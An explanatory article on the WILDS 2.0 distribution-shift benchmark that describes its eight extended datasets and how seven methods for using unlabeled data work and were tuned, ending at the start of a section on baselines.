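# Results of the WILDS 2.0 benchmark: does unlabeled data help models under distribution shift?

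## The benchmark and why unlabeled data was added to it

WILDS is a collection of ten public datasets for measuring how machine-learning models perform on data from hospitals, cameras, countries or users that their training data did not include. WILDS 2.0, released in December 2021, added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the datasets. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods of training on the new data and found that most did no better than ordinary training, which ignores unlabeled data. There were clear gains on only two datasets, one of tissue slides and one of satellite images.

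### Training in Europe, testing in Australia

Plant scientists estimate the density and health of a wheat field by finding its wheat heads, the grain-bearing spikes at the top of the plants. A model can learn to find them in overhead photographs from training photographs in which people have drawn a box around every head. In GlobalWheat, one of the WILDS datasets, the labeled training photographs come from 18 sessions in Europe, 13 of them in France. The final test uses 21 sessions in Australia and North America, where the wheat variety, lighting, background and camera may all differ. Such a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it is used on is called a *distribution shift*. Each session, with its own place, time and sensor, is a *domain*, a group of examples with a common origin.

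The standard way to train such a model is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). Given n labeled examples, each an input x with its correct answer y, ERM searches for the model f with the smallest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x), y), where ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer. Only labeled examples enter the sum, and in the wheat case they are all European. Sagawa and colleagues measured ERM's *in-distribution* (ID) accuracy, on new photographs from the European sessions, at 77.8%. Its *out-of-distribution* (OOD) accuracy, on the Australian and North American sessions, was 50.5%. The shift may not explain the whole gap, since some fields may be harder for any model. The WILDS team wrote for the Stanford AI Lab in 2021 that measuring such gaps is a subtle problem and depends on choosing the ID comparison carefully.

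### The first version

Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built WILDS with specialists who were already running into distribution shifts when they applied machine learning in their own fields. Sagawa (2020) announced seven datasets in *WILDS v1.0 Release*. The team added a code-completion dataset in version 1.1, and WILDS had ten datasets by July 2021, when the team presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML.

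According to the Stanford AI Lab account, a dataset had to meet two conditions to be included in WILDS. The split between training and test data had to reflect a situation practitioners face, and the shift had to cause a large drop in performance. The second condition ruled out some plausible candidates. In data from autonomous driving, policing and computational biology, the team either saw no substantial drop or traced the disparities to something other than a distribution shift. Because WILDS includes only shifts that caused a large drop, its results can't be used to estimate how often shifts reduce performance in general.

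Some of the datasets test *domain generalization*, where the test domains are new, as with the wheat fields. Others test *subpopulation shift*, where the model is scored on particular groups within the kind of data it trained on. A classifier of toxic comments, for instance, can do well on average and still flag harmless comments that mention Black people. The satellite dataset FMoW combines the two, since its test images come from later years than its training images and the score is the model's accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst.

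WILDS 1.0 had only labeled data. The team tested several existing algorithms for training robust models on it, and they did not consistently improve on ERM. Progress could then come from better algorithms for the same labeled data or from more information about the settings where a model would be deployed.

### What unlabeled data might add

Sagawa and colleagues point out that no model can be robust to every possible shift, so a training method needs some information about which shift to expect. Unlabeled data can provide it. For example, photographs from a field in Kansas contain a lot of information about Kansas wheat even if nobody has drawn boxes on them to label the wheat.

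Unlabeled data is also easy to get, often for reasons specific to the application. In the tumor dataset, Camelyon17, pathologists marked the tumors pixel by pixel on ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals, and the same hospitals supplied 90 more slides each without those markings. A motion-triggered wildlife camera can take 10,000 pictures in a month, but identifying the animals in them takes expertise. Measuring household wealth in an African village requires sending survey workers door to door, while satellites photograph the village anyway. For molecules, the label comes from a laboratory assay, but public databases contain the structures of millions of untested molecules.

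The argument that labels are expensive is weakest for the Amazon reviews, because the label is the star rating and nearly every review has one. Sagawa and colleagues concede this, but they included the dataset because unlabeled text is common in sentiment classification generally. The dataset stands in for cases where ratings are missing.

Unlabeled examples lack the labels a model must learn to predict, so the seven methods use them in one of three ways. Domain-invariant training penalizes differences between a model's internal features on labeled and unlabeled data. Self-training uses the model's own predictions as labels. Self-supervised pretraining first trains the model on a task made from the unlabeled inputs.

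### Four types of domain

WILDS 2.0 sorts domains by how their labels are used. *Source domains* supply labeled data for training. *Validation domains* supply labeled data for choosing training settings and deciding when to stop training. *Target domains* supply labeled data for the final test, and *extra domains* have no labels. Any of the four may supply unlabeled training data if people working on the application could realistically get it. GlobalWheat is the only dataset with unlabeled data from all four types. The wildlife and toxic-comment datasets have it from extra domains only.

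The wheat data has 18 source sessions, 8 validation sessions (seven in Asia and one in Sudan), 21 target sessions and 53 extra sessions. The paper's overview figure shows 11 validation and 18 target sessions, but its session-by-session list adds up to 8 and 21.

Unlabeled target data does not overlap with the test examples. For example, a model may train on unlabeled photographs from a Kansas session and then be tested on other photographs from the same session. This is reasonably realistic for a farm or hospital that has collected data before installing a model, but not for a model that must work immediately in a place nobody has sampled. In that case, only unlabeled data from source or extra domains could help.

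"Target data" can also come from only some of the targets. The 8,997 unlabeled target photographs of wheat come from nine of the 21 target sessions, all nine in Mexico or the United States. None come from Australia, where 11 of the test sessions took place.

### The eight extended datasets

For simplicity, Sagawa and colleagues used only one type of unlabeled data per dataset in their experiments. They used target data where it existed and extra data for the other two datasets. The table gives the number of examples of that type and the total number of unlabeled examples released. The labeled counts include the validation and test examples.

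| Dataset | Input | Prediction | Domain | Metric | Unlabeled type used | Labeled examples | Unlabeled, type used | Unlabeled, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera-trap photo | Animal species | Camera | Macro F1 | Extra | 203,029 | 819,120 | 819,120 |
| Camelyon17 | Patch of a tissue slide | Tumor or normal | Hospital | Average accuracy | Target | 455,954 | 600,030 | 2,999,307 |
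| FMoW | Satellite image | Building or land use | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy | Target | 141,696 | 173,208 | 340,469 |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Asset wealth index | Country, urban or rural | Lower of urban and rural correlation | Target | 19,669 | 55,275 | 261,396 |
| GlobalWheat | Field photo | Boxes around wheat heads | Photo session | Accuracy averaged over domains | Target | 6,515 | 8,997 | 59,439 |
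| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecular graph | Results of 128 assays | Molecular scaffold | Average precision | Target | 437,929 | 517,048 | 5,000,000 |
| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | Demographic group mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | Extra | 448,000 | 1,551,515 | 1,551,515 |
| Amazon | Product review | Star rating | Reviewer | 10th-percentile accuracy | Target | 539,502 | 268,761 | 3,462,668 |

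The PovertyMap counts are for one of five splits of the 23 countries into source, validation and target. A scaffold is the core structure that a group of molecules shares.

The experiments used about 4.0 million of the 14.5 million new unlabeled examples across all eight datasets. For Amazon, the unlabeled set used was only half the size of the labeled set. The results therefore cover only one amount of unlabeled data per dataset and don't show how the methods would perform with the full release.

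Macro F1 combines precision (the share of the model's identifications of a species that are right) with recall (the share of that species' animals it finds), then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Average precision serves a similar purpose for the molecules, where positive assay results are scarce. The PovertyMap score is the lower of two Pearson correlations between predicted and surveyed wealth, one for urban areas and one for rural areas. The Amazon score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so nine in ten reviewers get predictions at least as accurate. Four of the eight metrics measure performance where a model is weak, so a method that raised average accuracy without improving the worst region or group would not score better on them.

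WILDS 2.0 added no unlabeled data to two of the original ten datasets, Py150 and RxRx1. In Py150, the task is to predict the next piece of a program, and any existing program already contains the answer, so unlabeled code in this sense does not exist. In RxRx1, a model uses microscope images of cells to identify which gene the experimenters disturbed. Sagawa and colleagues left this dataset out because unlabeled data for the task is not typically available. Presumably, a laboratory that disturbs a gene records which one it was.

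### Why the earlier tests seemed too narrow

Researchers had been testing methods for using unlabeled data under distribution shift for years, and many of the methods did well, but the image tests were mostly of a few kinds. In datasets such as PACS and DomainNet, a model trains on photographs of objects and is tested on sketches or cartoons of the same types of objects, though few people will ever need to use a photo classifier on sketches. VisDA pairs synthetic renderings with real images. In another popular test, a model trains on MNIST's handwritten digits and is tested on SVHN's photographs of house numbers.

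The artificiality of a shift matters partly because there was already evidence that success on one shift often does not carry over to another. According to the Stanford AI Lab account, one method improves robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently harms it on real satellite images. The account also describes artificial shifts as useful for systematic study, because researchers know exactly what changed between training and test, and presents WILDS as a complement to them.

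The criticism that earlier benchmarks were narrow applies more to images than to text. Earlier text benchmarks covered realistic shifts, such as from news to social media or from one category of product review to another. The two WILDS text datasets instead measure performance on subpopulations, so they are more a different test than a broader one. Sagawa and colleagues knew of no standard benchmark of this type for molecules.

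### Comparing old and new results

WILDS 2.0 uses the same labeled training, validation and test sets and the same metrics as its predecessor. The WILDS team wrote in the release notes that all earlier results are "still current and directly comparable" with new ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore treat the two versions as a single benchmark and ask researchers to note which unlabeled data, if any, a method used.

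The release also changed the standard data augmentation for images, which is the set of random alterations made to each picture during training. On Camelyon17, augmentation alone raised ERM's score from 70.8% to 82.0%, without any unlabeled data. Comparing a new method's score with an old ERM score can therefore make unlabeled data look more useful than it is. For the image classification datasets, the safer baseline is the ERM run in the 2021 paper, which uses the same augmentation as the other methods.

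### The leaderboard and software in 2026

The public leaderboard gained a separate track for methods that use unlabeled data when Koh (2021) announced the update in *WILDS v2.0 Release*. The WILDS team writes on the current package page that the leaderboard "is no longer actively maintained", although the WILDS contact page still has an older line about active development.

The software has been better maintained, although a copy of the repository's records at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists no code changes between January 2024 and April 2025. The maintainers have since released version 2.0.1. They have also moved most of the data to the hosting site Hugging Face because its former host, CodaLab, has closed. According to WILDS's *Dataset downloads* page, the contents, splits and evaluation rules are unchanged, and the molecule data remains with the Open Graph Benchmark,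 the project it came from. Researchers can still run new methods on the 2021 test, but anyone looking for the best recent score has to search individual papers and check how each paper's models were trained.

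## The seven methods and what each does with unlabeled data

All seven methods train on the labeled examples much as ERM does, but they differ in how they use the unlabeled data. CORAL and DANN are domain-invariant methods; Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student use self-training; and SwAV and masked language modeling use self-supervised pretraining.

The formulas below split the model h into two parts, h(x) = g(f(x)). The *featurizer* f turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, and the *head* g turns the features into a prediction. The labeled loss is

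L_lab = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(A(x)), y).

This is the ERM loss, except that the model trains on A(x), a randomly altered copy of the image. Sagawa and colleagues used two levels of alteration. *Weak augmentation* only flips the image left to right at random. *Strong augmentation* also applies two operations from a pool that includes rotation, shearing and changes of brightness, contrast or color, and then masks out a patch. The labeled loss uses strong augmentation on every dataset that has augmentation. On the others, A(x) is x.

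Several of the methods originally used weaker augmentation or none. Sagawa and colleagues applied the same strong augmentation to all of them so that this difference would not affect the comparison.

### Why similar features might help

CORAL and DANN both rest on a theorem about binary classification. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that, with high probability, a classifier h trained on a source domain S has a target error of at most

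ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + J + 4 √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m].

Here ε_S(h) is the classifier's error on the source. The *divergence* d(S, T) measures how different the source and target inputs are for the family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family may disagree more often on one domain's inputs than on the other's, and the divergence is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rates. The *joint error* J is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the classifier in the family for which that sum is smallest.

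The last term accounts for the uncertainty in estimating d from m unlabeled examples per domain. It grows with v, which measures the family's flexibility. δ is the chance that the bound fails. For networks with millions of weights, this term is typically far above 1, so the theorem is more useful for designing methods than for guaranteeing the performance of any particular network.

The proof compares h with h*. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong there too or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which they disagree on the target. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus ½ d. They can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so the source rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound. For example, with a source error of 8%, a ½ d of 0.10 and a joint error of 4%,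 the target error is at most 22% plus the sampling term.

This kind of divergence can be estimated without class labels, by training a classifier to tell source inputs (marked 0) from target inputs (marked 1). *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) gives the estimate as 2(1 − 2e), where e is the classifier's error. The estimate is 0 if the classifier guesses at random (e = 0.5) and 2 if it separates the inputs perfectly. A divergence of 2 makes the bound uninformative, because half the divergence is already 1 and no error rate can exceed 100%. This may be common in practice. For example, slides from two hospitals that stain them differently can be easy to tell apart by color alone.

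Domain-invariant training therefore changes the features until the two sets are hard to tell apart. Its objective is

L = L_lab + λ · P(features of labeled data, features of unlabeled data),

where P is a penalty that grows with the difference between the two sets of features and λ sets its weight. Sagawa and colleagues searched for λ between 0.1 and 10 for both methods.

The weak point is the joint error, J, which the penalty does nothing to keep low and nobody can measure without target labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that adaptation may fail even when the divergence is zero. Making features more alike can also raise J by removing information that the head needs. If one country is much poorer than another, for example, features that reveal the country help to predict wealth, but the penalty pushes the model to discard them. Matching can also fail when a class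 is more common in one set than in the other, which matters for the tumor data.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes pairs of target problems that look identical from the source data but need different predictions. No method that learns only from the source can guarantee low error on both, and no penalty can remove this limit. One recent approach requires the learner to either produce a predictor with low error or reject the target data.

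### CORAL

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares two summaries of the features. In each training step, the model processes a batch of labeled examples and a batch of unlabeled ones. The method computes the mean of each feature in each batch, μ_L and μ_U, and the covariance matrices C_L and C_U, which record how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences:

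P = ‖μ_L − μ_U‖² + ‖C_L − C_U‖².

If one feature averages 0.2 on the labeled batch and 0.5 on the unlabeled batch, it adds 0.09 to the first term.

The penalty can't work alone. *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) points out that a network could reduce it to zero by mapping every input to the same point, which would make the features useless. The labeled loss prevents this, since a head can't classify anything from features that never vary. But the labeled loss alone can leave the features of the two domains far apart. In one of the paper's tests, a model trained on Amazon product photos had to recognize office objects in webcam pictures, and the two sets of features were more than 100 times further apart without the penalty than with it.

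Deep CORAL averaged 72.1% accuracy across six shifts of this kind, a modest gain over the 70.1% for the same network without adaptation. The images in all three domains show the same 31 types of object.

CORAL assumes that means and covariances capture the part of the shift that matters, but two sets of features can match on both and still differ. For example, a feature that is −1 half the time and +1 the other half has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a bell-shaped feature with most of its values near 0 can have the same mean and variance. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), a later chapter on the method, lists this as a limitation.

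Sun and Saenko's penalty compares only covariances. For the WILDS version, Sagawa and colleagues added the difference in means to the penalty, following an existing implementation, and added strong augmentation to both batches.

### DANN

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) replaces the fixed summaries with a second network. This *discriminator* D takes the features of an example and predicts whether it came from the labeled or the unlabeled data. Its loss is

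L_D = average of ℓ(D(f(A(x))), 1) over labeled examples + average of ℓ(D(f(A(u))), 0) over unlabeled examples,

where u is an unlabeled input. Training adjusts D to make L_D small. At the same time, it adjusts the featurizer and the head to make

L = L_lab − λ L_D

small. Because of the minus sign, the featurizer improves its own score when the discriminator does badly. Training ideally ends with features that still separate the classes but leave the discriminator guessing. After training, the discriminator has no further use.

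In the original design, a *gradient reversal layer* between the featurizer and the discriminator handles the two opposing goals in one pass. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced this layer, which passes the features forward unchanged. When the network works backward to compute how to adjust each weight, the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ. Without the reversal, ordinary training would make the features of the two domains easier to tell apart.

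Ganin and colleagues derived DANN directly from the theory of Ben-David and colleagues. The discriminator is the classifier that estimates the divergence, and it is retrained continuously as the features change. It can detect differences that means and covariances miss, but if it is too weak or badly tuned, the features may only appear to match. DANN therefore needs a low joint error and a discriminator that can still detect differences as the featurizer changes.

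Sagawa and colleagues followed the original, except that they added strong augmentation and set the featurizer's learning rate to a tenth of the head's. The learning rate controls how much the weights change at each training step.

Sagawa and colleagues chose CORAL and DANN as well-established examples of domain-invariant methods and acknowledge that newer ones can do better. Both methods treat all the labeled data as one domain and all the unlabeled data as another. In PovertyMap, for example, this puts the 13 source countries into one pool and the five target countries into the other. Some newer methods use the divisions within each pool, and the researchers expected these might suit WILDS better.

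### Pseudo-Label

The three self-training methods share the objective

L = L_lab + λ(t) · (1/m) Σ ℓ(h(A(u)), ŷ(u)),

where ŷ(u) is the pseudo-label for the unlabeled input u, m is the number of unlabeled inputs in the batch and λ(t) is a weight that may change with the training step t. For classification, the pseudo-label is a single class, the one with the highest predicted probability.

An example with invented numbers shows how the methods differ. An unlabeled camera trap photo shows an impala. At some point in training, the model gives a flipped copy of the photo a probability of 0.95 for impala, 0.04 for gazelle and 0.01 for everything else. For a strongly altered copy, rotated and darkened with a patch missing, the corresponding probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The model trains on a pseudo-label only if the probability of its class meets the confidence threshold of 0.9.

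Pseudo-Label takes both the pseudo-label and the prediction from the strongly altered copy. The highest probability for that copy is 0.60, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so the photograph adds nothing to the loss at this step. If the model later gives an altered copy a probability of 0.93 for impala, impala becomes the pseudo-label and the loss is −ln 0.93, or about 0.07. Because the pseudo-label and the prediction come from the same copy, the loss on any accepted image is at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Training pushes the probability of the pseudo-label closer to 1, so the method mostly makes the model more certain of what it already predicts.

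The weight on the unlabeled loss rises in a straight line during the first 40% of training:

λ(t) = λ · min(t / 0.4T, 1),

where T is the total number of steps and the full weight λ is 1. A tenth of the way through training, the weight is 0.25. The reason for the delay is that a model's early pseudo-labels are mostly wrong.

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) justified the method with the *cluster assumption*, which holds that examples of one class lie close together and that the boundary between two classes should run through the sparse region between them. The model's predictions are uncertain for images near the boundary. Training on the pseudo-labels of these images makes the predictions more certain, which tends to move the boundary away from regions with many images. With 600 labeled handwritten digits, adding unlabeled digits cut test error from 8.57% to 5.03%.

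Those unlabeled digits came from the same collection as the labeled ones. Under a distribution shift, the method also needs the model's confident predictions on the new data to be mostly right. If images of impalas from a new camera cluster tightly on the gazelle side of the decision boundary, Pseudo-Label will make the model more certain that they show gazelles.

Lee used neither a confidence threshold nor augmentation. Sagawa and colleagues added both to make the comparison with FixMatch fairer, and tuned the threshold between 0.7 and 0.95.

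### FixMatch

FixMatch takes the pseudo-label from the weakly altered copy and computes the loss on the strongly altered one. For one unlabeled image, the loss is

−log p(ŷ | strong copy) if p(ŷ | weak copy) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise,

where τ is the threshold and ŷ is the most probable class for the weak copy.

In the example, the model gives the flipped photograph a probability of 0.95 for impala. This passes the threshold, so impala becomes the pseudo-label. The model gives the strongly altered copy a probability of only 0.60 for impala, so the FixMatch loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. This is nearly five times the largest loss Pseudo-Label could get from any image at this threshold, and Pseudo-Label ignores this photograph at the same step. The FixMatch loss pushes the model to recognize an impala that is dark, rotated and partly hidden.

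This is called *consistency regularization*. It assumes that the alterations don't change the correct answer, so a model should give similar predictions for altered copies of the same image. FixMatch may help with a distribution shift if the alterations resemble it, as when random color changes imitate a difference in staining between hospitals. Like Pseudo-Label, it depends on the confident guesses being right. If the flipped photograph had scored 0.95 for gazelle, the model would have learned to label dark, rotated impalas as gazelles too.

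FixMatch keeps the weight on the unlabeled loss constant. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) found no need to raise it gradually and suggested that the threshold has the same effect. Few images pass the threshold early in training, when the model's predictions are uncertain, and more pass later. With only 250 labels, their model reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The labeled and unlabeled images again came from the same source.

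In the labeled loss, the original FixMatch altered images only weakly. Sagawa and colleagues strongly augmented labeled images as well as unlabeled ones in the WILDS version, because this slightly improved the score in a trial on DomainNet. Their search for the threshold also included values below the 0.95 that Sohn and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

### Noisy Student

Pseudo-Label and FixMatch produce new pseudo-labels at every step, from a model that is still learning. Noisy Student separates the two jobs:

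1. Train a *teacher* on the labeled data until it stops improving.
2. Use the teacher to label every unlabeled image once, from a weakly altered copy.
3. Train a *student* on the labeled and pseudo-labeled data until it stops improving.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat steps 2 and 3.

Sagawa and colleagues ran two rounds of Noisy Student, so the final model is the second student. Its loss is the labeled loss plus the average loss on the pseudo-labels, weighted equally. The noise in the method's name comes from training the student on strongly altered images and with *dropout*, which sets a random half of the values entering the last layer to zero at each step.

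Suppose the finished teacher gives the flipped impala photograph a probability of 0.55 for impala and 0.40 for gazelle. FixMatch would skip the image because 0.55 is below the threshold. Noisy Student has no threshold in the WILDS version, so it labels the image "impala" for the whole round. If the student gives a strongly altered copy a probability of 0.60 for impala, the loss is 0.51, as in the FixMatch example. After training, the first student labels the photograph again. If the teacher's two probabilities had been reversed, the first student would have trained on "gazelle" throughout, and only the second round could have corrected the label.

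The method assumes that the teacher's labels are right often enough for the student to gain more from the correct ones than it loses to the errors. Scattered errors do less damage than systematic ones. When the teacher mislabels a few impalas, correct labels on similar photographs can outweigh the mistakes, but when it mislabels every impala at one camera, the student has no correctly labeled impalas from that camera.

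Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, argued that noise lets a student model surpass its teacher. The teacher labels clean images, and the student learns to predict the same labels from distorted versions. They also criticized methods that take labels from a model still in training. Early on, such a model is inaccurate and uncertain, and training it to be consistent with itself can keep it that way. Sagawa and colleagues later used this difference between Noisy Student and the other methods to explain some of their own results.

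Xie and colleagues ran the original on a much larger scale, with 300 million unlabeled images and three rounds. They made the first student larger than its teacher and reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The WILDS version keeps the same network throughout, uses the ERM baseline as the first teacher, and leaves out *stochastic depth*, a form of noise that skips whole layers at random.

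Two other changes bear more directly on distribution shift. Xie and colleagues mostly used soft labels, which keep all the teacher's probabilities (0.55 impala, 0.40 gazelle), and found that these worked slightly better on unlabeled images unlike the training data. The WILDS version uses hard labels, which keep only the top class. Xie and colleagues also discarded images on which the teacher's confidence was 0.3 or less, because such images usually came from outside the domain. The WILDS version omits this filter. In WILDS, the images from outside the source domains are the ones that matter, so the filter could remove the most useful examples.

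### SwAV

SwAV and masked language modeling leave the labeled loss unchanged and use the unlabeled data only to set the weights the model starts from. The model first trains on a task made from the unlabeled inputs. It then gets a new head and trains on the labeled source data, a step known as *fine-tuning*. Both methods rely on the assumption that features good for the invented task are also good for the real one.

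*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduced SwAV, which trains a network to predict which cluster an image belongs to from a different view of it. Given a satellite image of an airport, for example, SwAV makes two altered versions, such as one crop with a runway and another with the terminal, in slightly different colors. The network turns them into lists of numbers, z₁ and z₂. SwAV also keeps a set of *prototypes*, lists of the same length that act as cluster centers and change during training. It compares z₁ with every prototype to give the first view a *code*, q₁, which describes how strongly that view belongs to each cluster. The second view gets a code, q₂, in the same way.

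The network then has to predict each view's code from the other view:

L = ℓ(z₁, q₂) + ℓ(z₂, q₁), with ℓ(z₁, q₂) = −Σ q₂(k) log p₁(k).

The sum runs over the prototypes k, and p₁(k) is the probability of cluster k that the network predicts from z₁. With three prototypes, suppose the terminal view has the code (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the network predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) from the runway view. The loss is about 0.84. If the prediction matched the code exactly, the loss would be about 0.64, the lowest value possible for that code. The loss falls when the runway and the terminal get similar features, even though the network has no label showing that both belong to an airport.

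The network could make codes easy to predict by giving every image the same one. SwAV prevents this by computing the codes for a whole batch at once and requiring that the images be spread equally over the prototypes. With 20 prototypes and a batch of 160 images, each prototype gets the equivalent of eight images. SwAV also predicts codes from several small, low-resolution crops of each image, but it computes codes only from the two large views because using small crops gave worse clusters.

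For the method to help, images in the same cluster should tend to have the same label. Filling the clusters equally could cause problems when some classes are much rarer than others, as with rare animals, although a common class can occupy several clusters. Caron and colleagues tested the features by training only a simple classifier on top of them. It reached 75.3% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 76.5% for a network trained entirely with labels. But the pretraining and test images were again of the same kind. When the pretraining images and the labeled images come from different domains, the benefit also depends on how augmentation connects images across domains and classes.

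Sagawa and colleagues applied SwAV as an extra training stage to networks that were already pretrained. For the satellite dataset FMoW, they took a network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further with SwAV on unlabeled target images, and then fine-tuned it on labeled source images. They set the number of prototypes to about ten times the number of classes, which meant about 20 for classifying tissue as tumor or normal. For PovertyMap, which has no classes, they used 1,000 because training was more stable than with 10 or 100. They tuned the fine-tuning stage as they did ERM, but kept SwAV's own settings close to the defaults to limit computation.

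### Masked language modeling

The text version of pretraining hides words and trains the model to fill them in. If a product review contains "the zipper broke after two weeks", the model might get the sentence without "zipper" and "weeks" and have to predict both from the rest. The loss is

L = −Σ log p(wᵢ | altered text),

where the sum runs over the hidden words wᵢ. To do well, the model has to pick up grammar and also some facts about the subject, such as which parts of a bag tend to break.

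*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the masking recipe that the WILDS experiments follow. It picks 15% of the *tokens* (words or pieces of words) at random for the model to predict. Of these, it replaces 80% with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It doesn't mask all of them because the mask symbol never appears during fine-tuning, so a model that had made predictions only at mask symbols would face unfamiliar input.

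Sagawa and colleagues started from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT pre-trained on general text. They continued pre-training it on the unlabeled comments or reviews for 1,000 steps of 8,192 text sequences each, then fine-tuned it on the labeled data. If each text makes one sequence, this is about five passes over the 1.55 million comments and about 30 over the 268,761 reviews. They did not tune this stage's settings either.

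The method can help only if the new text contains vocabulary or usage that the model has not already learned. BERT was originally trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. Online comments and product reviews differ in tone, but much of their language is ordinary English. The method also gives the model no information about which comments are toxic or how many stars a review deserves.

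### Which methods ran on which datasets

Sagawa and colleagues ran 35 of the 56 possible combinations of seven methods and eight datasets. The most common reason for a missing combination, accounting for eight of the 21, was a lack of suitable augmentations. FixMatch and SwAV need augmentations, or alterations to the input, that leave the correct answer unchanged, and Sagawa and colleagues defined these only for four image datasets. In a wheat photograph, shifting the picture moves the boxes around the wheat heads, and cropping it can remove some boxes. SwAV does not use the boxes, but it would train the network to give similar features to crops with different numbers of wheat heads. Without augmentation, the weak and strong copies of each example in FixMatch would be identical, and the method would be almost the same as Pseudo-Label.

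Noisy Student can run without augmentation, as it did on the wheat and molecule datasets, but this removes much of the noise that Xie and colleagues considered essential. Sagawa and colleagues did not run the method on the text datasets and gave no specific reason, though they could presumably have done so without augmentation.

On PovertyMap, the model predicts a number rather than a class. Sagawa and colleagues excluded Pseudo-Label there because hard pseudo-labels don't carry over easily to regression. If the model's prediction served as the label for the same copy of the image, the two would match and the loss would be zero. FixMatch and Noisy Student avoid this because their labels come from a different copy of the image or a different model. But a number has no class probability to compare with a threshold, so FixMatch on PovertyMap must differ somewhat from the method described above.

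| Dataset | Methods run | Methods left out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, Camelyon17, FMoW | CORAL, DANN, Pseudo-Label, FixMatch, Noisy Student, SwAV | Masked language modeling: needs text |
| PovertyMap | CORAL, DANN, FixMatch, Noisy Student, SwAV | Pseudo-Label: hard labels do not suit regression. Masked language modeling: needs text |
| GlobalWheat | Pseudo-Label, Noisy Student (no augmentation) | CORAL, DANN: no straightforward version for detecting objects. FixMatch, SwAV: augmentation can change the correct boxes. Masked language modeling: needs text |
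| OGB-MolPCBA | CORAL, DANN, Pseudo-Label, Noisy Student (no augmentation) | FixMatch, SwAV: augmentation for molecular graphs is not well developed. Masked language modeling: needs text |
| CivilComments | Pseudo-Label, masked language modeling | CORAL, DANN: labeled and unlabeled comments come from the same distribution. FixMatch, SwAV: need image augmentation. Noisy Student: no specific reason given |
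| Amazon | CORAL, DANN, Pseudo-Label, masked language modeling | FixMatch, SwAV: need image augmentation. Noisy Student: no specific reason given |

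## How the comparison was run, and a check on DomainNet

A method's score depends partly on its *hyperparameters*, the settings that are not learned during training, such as the learning rate or the penalty weight λ. A fair comparison must give every method a similar chance at good settings, and a realistic one must find them using only information that a user would have.

### Tuning and training

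For each method on each dataset, Sagawa and colleagues drew ten random combinations of hyperparameters and trained a model with each. They kept the combination that scored best on the labeled OOD validation data and used the same data to decide when to stop training. They then trained several more models with the chosen settings and tested them on the target domains.

Choosing settings this way avoids using target labels, but the best settings for the validation domains may not be the best for the target domains. In the wheat data, for example, settings that work well for Japanese fields may work less well for Australian ones. The two text datasets are exceptions. The validation and test comments in CivilComments come from the same distribution, as do the validation and test reviewers in Amazon, so mismatched validation data is unlikely to explain a method's failure on either dataset.

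ERM was the easiest method to tune because the search covered only its learning rate. For CORAL and DANN, the search also covered the penalty weight and the ratio of unlabeled to labeled examples in each batch (3:1, 7:1 or 15:1). For Pseudo-Label and FixMatch, it covered this ratio and the confidence threshold.

Ten draws are much more likely to find a good value for one setting than a good combination of three. Suppose a good model needs a learning rate in the correct third of the range. Ten draws have a 98% chance of landing there at least once. If the penalty weight must also fall in the correct third of its range, and only one of the three ratios works, the chance drops to 31%. These fractions are invented, but the methods with more settings did get the same number of draws.

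The methods that use unlabeled data had an advantage over ERM in training time, since Sagawa and colleagues let them process roughly twice as many batches. But much of each batch was unlabeled, so these methods saw the labeled data less often. On the satellite dataset FMoW, ERM made 60 passes over the labeled images, while a method using a 3:1 ratio of unlabeled to labeled images made 30 and one using a 15:1 ratio made 8.

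Pretraining with SwAV took about three days on four V100 GPUs for each dataset, and pretraining with masked language modeling took about three days on one. The other methods took less than a day on one V100. The researchers didn't tune the pretraining settings because pretraining took so much compute, so a weak result for SwAV or masked language modeling could partly reflect poor settings. The whole comparison took more than 600 runs and 7,000 GPU hours.

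The default settings in the public code differ from those used for the published scores. The WILDS release notes refer readers to a CodaLab worksheet for the exact values. CodaLab has closed, so anyone repeating the comparison may have to redo the hyperparameter search.

### A strong baseline and an informal ceiling

ERM used the same augmentation as the other methods and had its own learning rate search, which made it a stronger baseline than usual in this field.

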